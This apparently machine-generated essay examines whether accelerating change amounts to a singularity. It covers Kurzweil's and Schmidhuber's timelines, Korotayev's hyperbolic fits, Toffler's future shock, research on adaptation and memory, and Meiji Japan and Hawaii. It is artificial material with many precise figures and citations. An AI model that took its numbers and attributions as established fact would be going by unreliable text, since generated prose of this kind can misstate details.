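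It is hard to know which level matters. Kurzweil chose the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. With yearly doubling, even a thousandfold error in that figure would shift the date by only ten years. But Kurzweil acknowledged that the hardware would not supply the software, and he had no comparable curve for software.

He did not mention that the event horizon in his metaphor, unlike the horizon in Khrushchev's joke, does not retreat as a traveller approaches. Yet according to general relativity, someone who falls through the event horizon of a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual at the crossing. A boundary can therefore have a definite place and still be imperceptible to the person crossing it, as Kelly claims about the singularity in his other argument.

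### Seeing a transition from inside

Kelly considered this second argument more important. He wrote that a change from one level of organisation to the next is visible only from the new level, once that level has been reached. If a neuron could notice anything, it would see a brain's growth as a slow gathering of more neurons, with no moment at which a mind appeared. To show that nobody could have noticed the invention of language, he imagined a comic scene in which one caveman by a fire suddenly announces that they are all talking, in words, and another asks whether he has finished with his bone. Kelly therefore expected life to seem ordinary throughout the next hundred years.

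Kelly's argument doesn't depend on any curve, so Kurzweil's points about charts don't answer it. Its weakness is that his examples were all either very slow, like language, which probably took many thousands of years to develop, or involved things that cannot observe, like neurons. People in the nineteenth century did notice changes as they happened. Heine announced a new era in the week the railways opened, and merchants saw the delay to London disappear in a single summer. Kelly also repeated the technology investor Esther Dyson's comparison of the singularity to waking up, because dreamers don't know that they could be awake. But people who wake up know it within seconds, and if a transition is that quick, the fact that it can't be seen from inside is not much comfort.

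Kurzweil's book comes closer to Kelly than either of them acknowledged. Kurzweil wrote that the rupture would appear from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than those of today and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one calendar year "would be like a millennium". They would experience a thousand years of change at an ordinary pace, while anyone whose brain still ran at the old speed would see it all happen in one year. On this account, whether the change is a rupture depends on whether the observer has sped up too.

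In 2026 a reader of the reposted essay objected that phase transitions are not about the rate of change. The rules can shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when steadily heated water starts to boil. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) similarly distinguishes accounts of the singularity that rely on acceleration from those that rely on a discontinuity. Kelly replied that the reader was right and admitted that he had confused phase transitions with the rate of change. He "whole heartedly" agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now". This is a large concession, because his first argument shows that an exponential curve contains no break but gives no reason to rule one out while the curve continues.

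### Halving intervals that end in 2040

Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks, began with the history of computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later. Kurt Gödel and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing a century after Babbage, and the Web followed half a century later, in 1990. If each interval is half the one before, the next revolution was due by 2015 and the series would end between 2030 and 2040.

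Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* then extended the pattern to all of human history. He set the end point, which he called Omega, at 2040 and counted backwards in 80-year lifetimes, doubling the distance at every step. The table converts his lifetimes into dates. Its last two entries follow the version in his survey of AI's past and future, *2006* (2007).

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events he assigns to it |
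|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Farming |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer, Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, European voyages and printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
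| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Many computers more powerful than brains |
| ⅛ | 2030 | Perhaps a runaway of self-improving machines |

Schmidhuber claimed that the dates were accurate to within about 10 per cent, but several entries cover more time than that allows. For the row at 1400, 10 per cent is 64 years. The Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1280 and the Reformation began in 1517, so both are nearly twice that far from 1400. With so many events to choose from, one can be found for almost any row. A reader in 2026 could fill in 2020 with language models or the COVID-19 pandemic.

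Schmidhuber asked readers to treat his list skeptically. He explained that he was born in 1963, very much wanted to witness Omega and could not expect to live long past 2040, which might lead him to find patterns that suited his wishes and ignore the rest. He suspected Kurzweil of the same bias, since all the historians Kurzweil consulted were alive at about the same time.

To show how history might look from another time, Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444. Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, so this historian would expect history to converge in 1540.

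### How memory could make history accelerate

Schmidhuber's explanation, the memory hypothesis, is that people and societies record recent events more densely than old ones, and keep only a few from the distant past. They might give the period from two to four lifetimes ago as much space in memory, or in a history book, as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, which is twice as long. He thought this might be why there had always been plenty of prophets who believed that the end was near.

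The mathematics is short. Suppose that the number of remembered events per year, for a time T years ago, is

density = c / T

where c is a constant. The number of remembered events between T₁ and T₂ years ago is then c · ln(T₂/T₁), which depends only on the ratio of the two times. Every doubling of distance contains the same number of events. The typical gap between neighbouring events is one divided by the density:

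gap = T / c

Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(T) − log(c), a straight line on Kurzweil's axes that slopes down to the present. The derivation does not depend on the year in which the observer lives or on any real acceleration. Important events could have happened at a steady rate for ten thousand years, and an observer at any date would still draw the same line sloping down to their own present.

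Schmidhuber's list corresponds to a c of about 1.44, at which each event is half as long ago as the one before. (When events are this sparse, the exact gap is T/2, still a fixed share of T.) An observer in 1525 with such a memory would list events from 1125, 1325, 1425, 1475 and 1500. An observer in 2025 would list events from 1625, 1825, 1925, 1975 and 2000, and would have a single event for the four centuries from 1225 to 1625. Most of the earlier observer's milestones would have dropped out or merged.

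Something like this has happened to the imagined historian's three events. Printing, the voyages and the Reformation were separate steps in 1525, but Schmidhuber's table puts them all in one row. Because the historian is invented, this example illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. A proper test would compare the spacing of events in real chronicles written in different centuries.

The hypothesis also fixes Kelly's example. Franklin would not have found a singularity in 1800 using Modis's milestones, but he might well have found one using a list made from memory, because events of the 1770s, 1780s and 1790s would have crowded the end of it.

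### Series that nobody had to remember

Memory cannot account for all of the acceleration, because some series don't depend on anyone's view of what was important. Population estimates include people whether or not historians remember them, and population growth rose from almost nothing to about 2 per cent a year. Shipping records and newspapers show how fast news travelled, and they were made as the news arrived. Coal output and patents were also recorded. A model by Korotayev and colleagues uses the same feedback between population and technology as Kremer's. According to *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, it reproduces more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962.

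Patents are the closest of these to Kurzweil's paradigm shifts. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) examines the idea that inventors mostly combine earlier inventions, so the number of possible new ones grows faster than exponentially and would reach infinity at a finite date. Whether the paper's model produces a singularity depends on how varied the combinations are and how quickly old inventions fall out of use. The paper also cites earlier research that found truly new capabilities were appearing more slowly, even though inventors had an almost endless supply of combinations.

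The acceleration of the past few centuries was real, but the measured series and the lists of milestones differ on the past fifty years. Population growth has fallen since the 1960s, and energy use has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the two decades before. On the lists, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking up to the present. Computing, which kept improving quickly, may explain some of the difference, but we would also expect it if people included too many recent events because they remember them better.

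### Korotayev's date of 2029

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first saw such lists. He had many complaints about which milestones their compilers had chosen, how they described them and how they dated them. He changed his mind after fitting an equation to two of the lists. He turned each wait into a rate by dividing one by it, so that a wait of fifty years became 0.02 milestones a year, and then looked for the date that gave the best fit. For Modis's list the result was

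milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fitted exponent was 1.003, almost exactly the 1 of a simple hyperbola, and the equation accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. A second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gave a singularity date of 2027, with an exponent of 1.01 and an equally close fit. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, shared no sources and agreed on few milestones.

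The analysis shows that the chart's curve is a hyperbola. Kurzweil and Kelly had both called it exponential, but an exponential is not straight when both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil's own figures show the mismatch. The wait that followed the personal computer was fourteen years. If waits halved every decade, the wait seventy years earlier would have been 128 times as long, or almost 1,800 years, but the chart shows a few decades. A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, has a special date, so Kelly's argument from exponentials does not apply to the chart he was criticising.

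Korotayev's fit still has the selection problem. A memory with density c/T produces the same equation he found, with an exponent of exactly 1 and a singularity date equal to the observer's own date. Modis and Panov used different books but compiled their lists within about a year of each other, in 2002 and 2003. If both had looked back with the same kind of memory, their lists would have given the same date even if they differed in every other way.

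The close fit is weak evidence too. The wait from one milestone to the next cannot be longer than the time since that wait began, and very short waits are rare because Modis merges events that lie close together. He explains in a later update that he groups events in time bins that widen geometrically towards the past. This grouping spaces the milestones in roughly the pattern the chart shows.

The fitted dates lie about 25 years after the lists were made, which counts against a pure memory effect. But a few recent milestones decide the date. By Korotayev's equation, the wait between milestones that began in 1775 implies a singularity in 2032, the one that began in 1900 implies 2003, and the one that began in 1950 implies 2042. The wait that followed Greek democracy implies 1611. Adding the personal computer, which is on Kurzweil's list, at 1975 would cut the wait after 1950 from 45 years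 to 25 and change its implied date from 2042 to 2001. Other researchers have got quite different dates from such lists. Panov himself calculated 2004 using another method, and Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 from his own list.

Korotayev looked for support in the population equation, whose date of 2027 matches Panov's, though he attributed much of the match to coincidence. He also cited Alexey Fomin, who found that from one milestone to the next, population grew by about the same factor as the time between milestones shrank. That follows if both series are hyperbolas with the same end date, so it adds little support.

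He did not expect anything to become infinite around 2029. Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the date in the equation, and he thinks the pace of milestones has already begun to slow in the same way. He therefore reads the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point where acceleration ends.

Modis agrees about the slowdown, and enough time has passed to test his forecasts. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) extended his original list of milestones in two ways. If the intervals between milestones had kept shrinking by a constant factor, five new ones would have arrived in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but he saw none that ranked with the internet or nuclear energy. A bell-shaped curve, on which change peaks around now and then declines, put the next milestone in 2033.

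A year later, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) added the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years ahead of that forecast. Modis's new curve puts the next milestone around 2050. He had written to more than a hundred Nobel laureates for suggestions, and one of the lists he combined came from ChatGPT, whose 25 milestones he checked and edited. He was judging the importance of AI about two years after the date he gave for its emergence. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 would have had eight years to judge the Reformation and would have been right that it mattered, but history did not converge in 1540.

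## Individuals: Toffler's Future Shock and how people get used to change

Kelly expected life to go on feeling ordinary however fast the world changed. The American journalist Alvin Toffler had argued the opposite in his 1970 best-seller *Future Shock*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he defined future shock as the stress and disorientation people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". Toffler had coined the term in a 1965 magazine article, by analogy with culture shock. Unlike travellers who can't cope with a foreign country, people suffering from future shock can't return to the society they were used to.

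### A limit on how much change a person can take

Toffler thought that the body and mind can absorb only a limited amount of novelty, and that beyond this limit people make bad decisions, withdraw or fall ill. He also thought that novelty was reaching people faster every year, so more of them would cross the limit. Future shock is therefore a discontinuity within a single life, and if Toffler is right, people will not keep adapting to ever faster change.

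Toffler illustrated the acceleration by dividing the past 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent the first 650 in caves. Only the last 70 had writing, and most of the goods in daily use in 1970 had appeared during the 800th. Schmidhuber later made a similar count using lifetimes of 80 years. Westfahl (2022), in *Future Shock by Alvin Toffler*, summarises the forecast as a shift to a "superindustrial" society with potentially ruinous effects on its citizens. One strain was "overchoice", which SuperSummary explains as the point at which more options paralyse people instead of freeing them.

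Toffler cited soldiers who broke down in combat, disaster survivors and travellers with culture shock as evidence that the limit exists. All of them had too much to deal with, but the soldiers and disaster survivors were also in danger or had lost people they loved, so their cases can't show that novelty alone does harm.

### The life-change scale

His best numerical evidence came from the psychiatrist Thomas Holmes and his colleague Richard Rahe, who published a list of 43 life events in 1967. They had asked about 400 people to judge how much readjustment each event required compared with marriage, which they fixed at 50 points. The death of a husband or wife scored 100, divorce 73, losing a job 47, moving house 20 and Christmas 12. Holmes and Rahe expected people with high total scores for a year to fall ill more often, whether or not they had welcomed the events.

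Rahe tested this on about 2,500 American sailors, comparing their scores for the previous six months with their medical records for the next six. The correlation was 0.118, which, when squared, means the scores accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the research in *Science* in 1976 and found that correlations were usually below 0.3, so the scores usually accounted for less than 9 per cent of the variation.

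Even these figures may be too high, because the list used to predict illness includes personal illness and possible symptoms of it, such as changes in sleeping and eating habits.

The scale also treats good and bad events alike. Someone who marries, has a baby, changes career, takes out a mortgage and moves house scores 176, while someone whose only event is the death of their spouse scores 100. Later researchers found that most of the harm comes from unwelcome events. This counts against Toffler's claim that change is a strain whether it is good or bad.

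The idea of an overload has held up somewhat better. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* describes research on 37 kinds of adversity. People who reported between one and nine had higher wellbeing than those who reported ten or more, but also higher than those who reported none. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* similarly suggests that an event with little immediate effect can do lasting harm if it keeps happening. So there may well be a limit, but it seems to apply to misfortune rather than to change in general.

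A bigger gap in Toffler's argument is that the scale gives no points for new technology, such as a first television or a first flight. His argument therefore depended on technical change making people move, change jobs and separate more often, as he expected it would. In the United States, two of the trends he relied on did not continue. According to the Census Bureau, about one American in five moved house each year in the 1960s, and fewer than one in ten does now. The median worker had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024.

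Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, argues that the exact opposite of future shock happened, and finds it curious that Toffler's early article discussed technological change so much and social change so little. GZERO Media's *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all* observes that the world did not collapse after 1970, and that the book underrated society's ability to adapt. The point about society is fair, but Toffler's claim was about individuals, and a society can survive while many of its members do badly.

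### Has daily life sped up?

People might have few major upheavals and still find every day more hurried. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa holds that they do. In a 2005 book translated as *Social Acceleration*, he distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life. Faster technology ought to leave people with more free time, so Rosa has to explain why it doesn't:

time needed = number of tasks × time per task

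Suppose a clerk writes ten letters a day at twelve minutes each, which takes two hours. With email, each message takes six minutes, but the clerk writes forty a day, which takes four hours. People become more rushed whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the time per task shrinks.

Rosa measures social change by how long experience remains a reliable guide, which develops Koselleck's idea of a widening gap between experience and expectation. A trade once passed from parent to child for many generations. Later, people typically chose one for life, and Rosa argues that they must now expect to have several. If so, one person increasingly lives through as much change as was once spread over forty generations.

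Researchers can test the claim about the pace of life with time diaries, in which people record what they did throughout a day instead of saying how busy they are. Cornwell, Gershuny and Sullivan (2019) trace the method to studies by British socialists before the First World War and to Soviet research in the 1920s. In the British surveys of 2000–01 and 2014–15, people filled in a diary for one weekday and one weekend day, recording their main activity in each ten-minute slot and anything else they were doing at the same time. The first survey collected roughly 21,000 diary days and the second roughly 16,500.

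Oriel Sullivan and Jonathan Gershuny compared the diaries in 2018. If life had sped up, the diaries should show days broken into more and shorter episodes, with more multitasking. Sullivan and Gershuny found no general increase of this kind, and people did not feel more rushed in 2015 than in 2000. Sexton reports in *The idea that people are busier than ever is surprisingly untrue* that people were also sleeping more, an average of eight and a half hours by 2015. Gershuny and Sullivan suggested that people believe sleep has declined because they expect it to in a round-the-clock society. They called the speeding-up of life more of a "folk narrative" than something people experience from day to day.

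Broadband and smartphones reached most British homes in the fifteen years between the surveys, so comparing the two is a reasonable test of Rosa's theory. But a ten-minute slot can't record a five-second glance at a phone, and an average can hide groups whose days did become more hectic. *The paradoxical habits of busyness and the complexity of intimate time-space*, a close reading of three British diaries about time pressure, also questions whether time has changed in the same way for everybody. Rosa could add that the surveys did not test his claim about experience going out of date. The surveys therefore count against a general rise in the pace of daily life in Britain, but they don't settle the rest of his theory.

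### Wellbeing after a shock

Getting used to a change can mean no longer noticing it, feeling as well as before it, or coping with it in practice. Any of these can happen without the others. A widower may run a household competently for years while still grieving, and a town's residents may stop talking about the rising sea without building a sea wall.

Psychologists have studied well-being the most. The theory of the hedonic treadmill holds that each person has a usual level of happiness and returns to it after good or bad events. Its best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues of 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners rated their happiness at 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, hardly above the comparison group's 3.8. The paralysed group's rating was only 3.0, although people often cite the study as proof that this group recovered too. The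 study also had no record of how anyone had felt beforehand.

Panel surveys solve that problem by questioning the same people every year, so researchers can compare their answers before and after an event. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who concluded that people adapted completely to marriage, but that many had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. The evidence on bereavement is less consistent. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery from the death of a spouse takes about seven years and may be incomplete even then, while *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* cites research that found no long-term effect.

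Richard Lucas, who did much of this work, summed it up: "Happiness levels do change, adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter" (quoted in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*).

Unemployment matters most here because it is a common way for new technology to hurt people, as it did the handloom weavers. A 2004 study by Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for fifteen years. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found work again. Losing a job again lowered life satisfaction just as much. If technology made people change occupations several times in a life, with a spell out of work each time, this study gives no reason to think that unemployment would become easier with practice.

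### The end of history illusion

People may also underestimate how much they themselves will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 people recruited through a television show's website took a short personality test. The psychologists then randomly assigned them to answer it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, for example, since both cover the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than younger people expected.

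Two more studies found the same for values such as security and success, and for preferences such as a favourite food or best friend. The psychologists concluded that people see the present as the moment when they have finally become who they will be for the rest of their lives.

If people thought about the world this way, they would see great change behind them and little ahead, the reverse of expecting a singularity. But Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that nobody had shown that the effect extends to other people or to human culture.

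Jarrett mainly objected that the psychologists had not followed anyone over time, so people might have exaggerated their past change instead of underestimating their future change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this using another American survey, MIDUS, which tested the same people about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the psychologists' own sample, the agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, but 0.65 between current and predicted personality. The memories therefore matched the real amount of change, while the forecasts underestimated it. However, the surveys used different questionnaires, so the comparison is rough.

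A second, mathematical objection is that the forecasts would show less change than the memories even if everybody understood their prospects perfectly. Suppose someone is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Their best single forecast is no change, yet they are certain to change by one point. To avoid this problem, the psychologists asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, without naming a direction. The gap remained, so uncertainty about direction can't account for all of it.

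Later researchers used surveys that followed the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared how 2,390 Americans in the MIDUS survey had predicted they would rate their satisfaction with life, from 0 to 10, with the ratings they gave nine years later. They found that most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that average satisfaction can stay much the same while each person's rises and falls. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that the direction of each person's change also matters.

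The figures in that reply largely reconcile the two sides. People expected to move by an average of 0.82 points, regardless of direction, and actually moved by 0.97. About 36 per cent expected too little change, 26 per cent too much, and 38 per cent were right. The tendency to expect too little change is therefore small, and most people don't show it. When direction is included, people in their thirties to fifties expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

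Young people show a similar optimism. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they did not expect to get worse. Students whose personality scores fell by 12 points out of 100 over the year had predicted a rise of almost 4.

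Part of that measured change may be noise, because people answer the same question slightly differently on different days. Noise adds to the difference between answers from two sittings, but much less to the difference between a first answer and a forecast made in the same sitting. The longer of the two personality tests gave more consistent answers from week to week, and it was the only measure that did not fit the pattern of underestimation.

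In the newest study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much various characteristics change in other people between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality as changing less than almost anything else. But surveys of nearly 167,000 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and sometimes more.

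But people are sometimes right to expect stability. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults under 40 expected their openness to new experience to stay the same, which is roughly what happens at that age. The gap between remembered and expected change also varies by country. For life satisfaction, it was about twice as large among Americans as among Japanese people.

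### Weather and the moving baseline

Studies of the end of history illusion ask people about themselves. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) instead examines how people respond to a change in the world around them. Moore and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, and at different times of year, so the researchers could test whether people still remarked on temperatures that were unusual by 1980s standards but had become common locally.

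People commented on unusual cold at first, but after about five years of it they no longer mentioned it more than usual. The data suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Their sense of normal weather would therefore change much faster than one generation replaces another.

The researchers also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made people's language more negative, and the effect remained after five to ten years of exposure, long after people's comments about such weather had faded.

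The study is limited because Twitter users are not typical Americans and its estimates for heat are less precise than those for cold. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

Their model of the baseline is simple enough to apply to other kinds of change. The temperature that people regard as normal is a weighted average of past years:

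normal = w₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + w₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

The weights add up to one. If the temperature rises by a steady amount each year, then

change people notice = yearly rise × average age of the remembered years

If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and people compare the weather with remembered years that are four years old on average, it always seems about 0.2 °C warmer than normal, however hot it eventually gets. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to projections for a century of high emissions, about a quarter of the years seemed cooler than normal.

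A moving baseline hides growth at a steady rate but not every kind of acceleration. If people always compare the present with five years ago, growth of 3 per cent a year always appears as a rise of 16 per cent, so no year stands out. When growth is hyperbolic, the five-year rise gets larger as the curve nears the date at which it would reach infinity.

| Years left on the hyperbola | Rise compared with five years earlier |
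|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 500% |

If people judge progress against only the last few years, exponential progress would always feel ordinary, as Kelly expects, and hyperbolic progress would feel ordinary until the last decade or two. People seem to judge the weather this way, but nobody has measured whether they judge technology the same way.

Death records show how well people cope with heat in practice, which their comments and mood do not. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on American death rates fell by about 75 per cent over the twentieth century. Almost all of that decline came after 1960, and home air conditioning explained nearly all of it. People on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within about five years, but hot days took decades to become less deadly, and that depended largely on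 people having air conditioning and the money to run it.

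## Cultures: Japan after 1853, and peoples for whom change was a break

Whole peoples have met, within one lifetime, machines and institutions that others took centuries to develop. Since nobody has travelled from 1026 to 2026, these meetings are the nearest thing to a real test of the thousand-year comparison. They could be harsher than the imagined journey, because the outsiders often brought guns, diseases and demands as well as machines. They were easier in one respect, because the outsiders had lived with the machines long enough to write manuals, which nobody can do for a technology that no one has used yet.

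In 1853 American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay, near what is now Tokyo. Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. Perry returned in 1854 with a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras, and by 1858 the United States had forced Japan to open to trade.

*Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, by Broadberry, Bassino and colleagues, estimates that Japanese income per head grew by 0.08 per cent a year over those eleven centuries, doubling about every 870 years. *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, by Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), estimates that it then rose by 45 per cent between 1874 and 1909, within the lifetime of a single adult. That rise would have taken about 460 years at the average pace of 730 to 1874. Growth had already picked up after 1721, and at the pace of 1721 to 1846 the same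 rise would have taken about 160 years.

### Reforms first, factories later

In 1868 rebels overthrew the shogunate and began to govern in the name of the young Emperor Meiji, who reigned until 1912. Their reforms came much faster than income grew. The last column of the table gives the age of someone who was ten when Perry arrived.

| Year | Change | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Government translators publish an English–Japanese dictionary | 19 |
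| 1870 | Telegraph between Tokyo and Yokohama | 27 |
| 1871 | Central government abolishes about 270 feudal domains | 28 |
| 1872 | Compulsory elementary schooling; first railway | 29 |
| 1873 | Conscription; land tax payable in money | 30 |
| 1876 | Samurai lose their stipends and the right to wear swords | 33 |
| 1890 | Constitution in force; first elected parliament | 47 |
| 1896 | Manufactured goods reach about 60 per cent of exports | 53 |

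The domains had had their own armies, and *Japan's Industrial Revolution* calls their abolition a form of coup d'état.

Seeing the machines did little by itself. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses a dictionary of 300,000 words to date each Japanese word's first appearance in writing. Before the 1860s about 100 new words appeared each year, and the number hardly changed in the decade after Perry's visit. It rose to about 500 a year after the dictionary of 1862 and its larger printing in 1866, and to more than 1,000 after a bigger dictionary in 1871. In 1866 the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi gave the telegraph its Japanese name, *denshin*, by joining the characters for "electric" and "message".

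Without such words, learning was slow. When the lord of Satsuma, in the far south-west, came across an English book on cotton spinning, he had to send it to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which his technical adviser could read. That took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after he hired the adviser. The number of technical books in Japanese doubled every 44 years between 1600 and 1860, and every eight years between 1870 and 1900. Government employees did most of the translating, and the government also hired 2,400 foreigners to teach and advise.

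Industry followed about thirty years after contact. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of exports until 1883, and then their share more than doubled in thirteen years. Juhász and colleagues argue that the technical books made this possible. They compared the wording of British patents with that of technical manuals for each industry to see which industries had most to gain from British inventions. Those industries grew faster in Japan, but only after 1890, and the pattern does not appear in regions whose languages had few technical books. The timing fits well, although the first children from the compulsory schools were growing up in the same years, so the books also had more readers.

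Income took even longer to respond. Broadberry and colleagues put Japanese income per head at 29.9 per cent of the British level in 1874 and 29.1 per cent in 1890, so twenty years of sweeping reform had not narrowed the gap. By 1909 the figure was 32.5 per cent.

Schooling also took a generation to spread. Most parents at first refused to send their children, and the education ministry admitted in an 1877 report that people did "not yet see education as useful". In the early 1870s about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls attended, and by 1879 the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. Juhász and colleagues report 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls for 1890, but the ministry's series reaches those levels only in 1900. In 1909 more than 90 per cent of new conscripts could write a formal letter in all but one of the 47 prefectures. Those conscripts were about twenty, so their results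 show what schools achieved in the 1890s but are little evidence of their parents' literacy.

### "Two lives in one body"

Fukuzawa, born in 1835 into a poor samurai family, became the best-known advocate of Western learning. In 1875 he wrote that he had lived through a change "as if living two lives in one body". *Learning from "An Outline of a Theory of Civilization"* (Nishizawa, 2025) quotes the phrase from the introduction to Fukuzawa's most ambitious book. The argument from standpoint assumes that people who adjust to a change don't feel a leap, but Fukuzawa adapted extremely well and still described a break in his own experience.

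Fukuzawa also had reason to be afraid. According to Celarent (2014), in *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization by Fukuzawa Yukichi*, opponents of Western influence were murdering people like him, and he stayed indoors after dark for fifteen years. His colleague Obata Tokujirō warned in February 1875 that "the hearts of the people are on the verge of collapse". Obata hoped that older "bonds" would hold the country together, such as shared stories, language and customs, along with respect for a single government.

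The fear was reasonable. The conscription decree of 1872 used the term "blood tax", and some villagers took this literally. In 1873 crowds in western Japan burned schools and officials' houses, and killed members of the outcaste communities to whom the government had just granted legal equality. Farmers revolted in 1876 against the new land tax, and the government cut it from 3 per cent of the value of their land to 2.5 per cent. The samurai, who with their families made up about one person in twenty, lost their income and status within a decade, and several groups rebelled. In the last and largest rising, in Satsuma in 1877, more than ten thousand people died, and an army of largely conscripted commoners defeated the samurai.

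By the end of the century doctors were diagnosing widespread "nerve fatigue", which many Japanese blamed on modern civilisation. This is poor evidence that the speed of change in Japan was making people ill, as in Toffler's future shock. The diagnosis came from the United States, where people had not lived through several centuries of change in one lifetime.

Fukuzawa ended up content with much of what had happened. Liberty Fund (2022) notes that his autobiography, published two years before he died in 1901, singled out the end of feudal privileges and Japan's victory over China in 1895.

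### Hawaii after 1778

Captain James Cook's ships reached Hawaii in 1778. Nobody had counted the population, and estimates range from 200,000 to a million. The National Library of Medicine's *1936*, an entry in a timeline of Native health, uses the common figure of 300,000. Swanson (2019), in *A New Estimate of the Hawaiian Population for 1778*, arrived at 683,200 by running a population forecast in reverse. According to the Pew Research Center, Swanson started from the survival of each five-year age group between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. That is a long way to project back, through more than a century of irregular epidemics.

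Later counts are much more reliable. Tables from the Office of Hawaiian Affairs give 51,531 Native Hawaiians in 1872, which allows a rough calculation of the loss from each starting figure.

| Assumed population in 1778 | Decline by 1872 | Average decline per generation of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 74% | 30% |
| 300,000 | 83% | 37% |
| 683,200 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 55% |

Even by the lowest estimate, the population fell by three-quarters in less than a century. Venereal disease left many women unable to have children. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs' *Estimated Population of the Hawaiian Islands* lists epidemics including influenza in 1826; mumps in 1839; measles, whooping cough and influenza in 1848–49; and smallpox in 1853.

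Hawaiians took up foreign ideas quickly. Most adults learned to read within a few decades of the missionaries' arrival in 1820. The kingdom had a written constitution in 1840, half a century before Japan, and its royal palace had electric light before the White House did. But Hawaiians had no immunity to measles, whereas Japan had already had smallpox and measles for a thousand years. Foreign ships brought a deadly cholera epidemic to Japan in 1858, but its population still grew from about 35 million in 1872 to 50 million in 1912.

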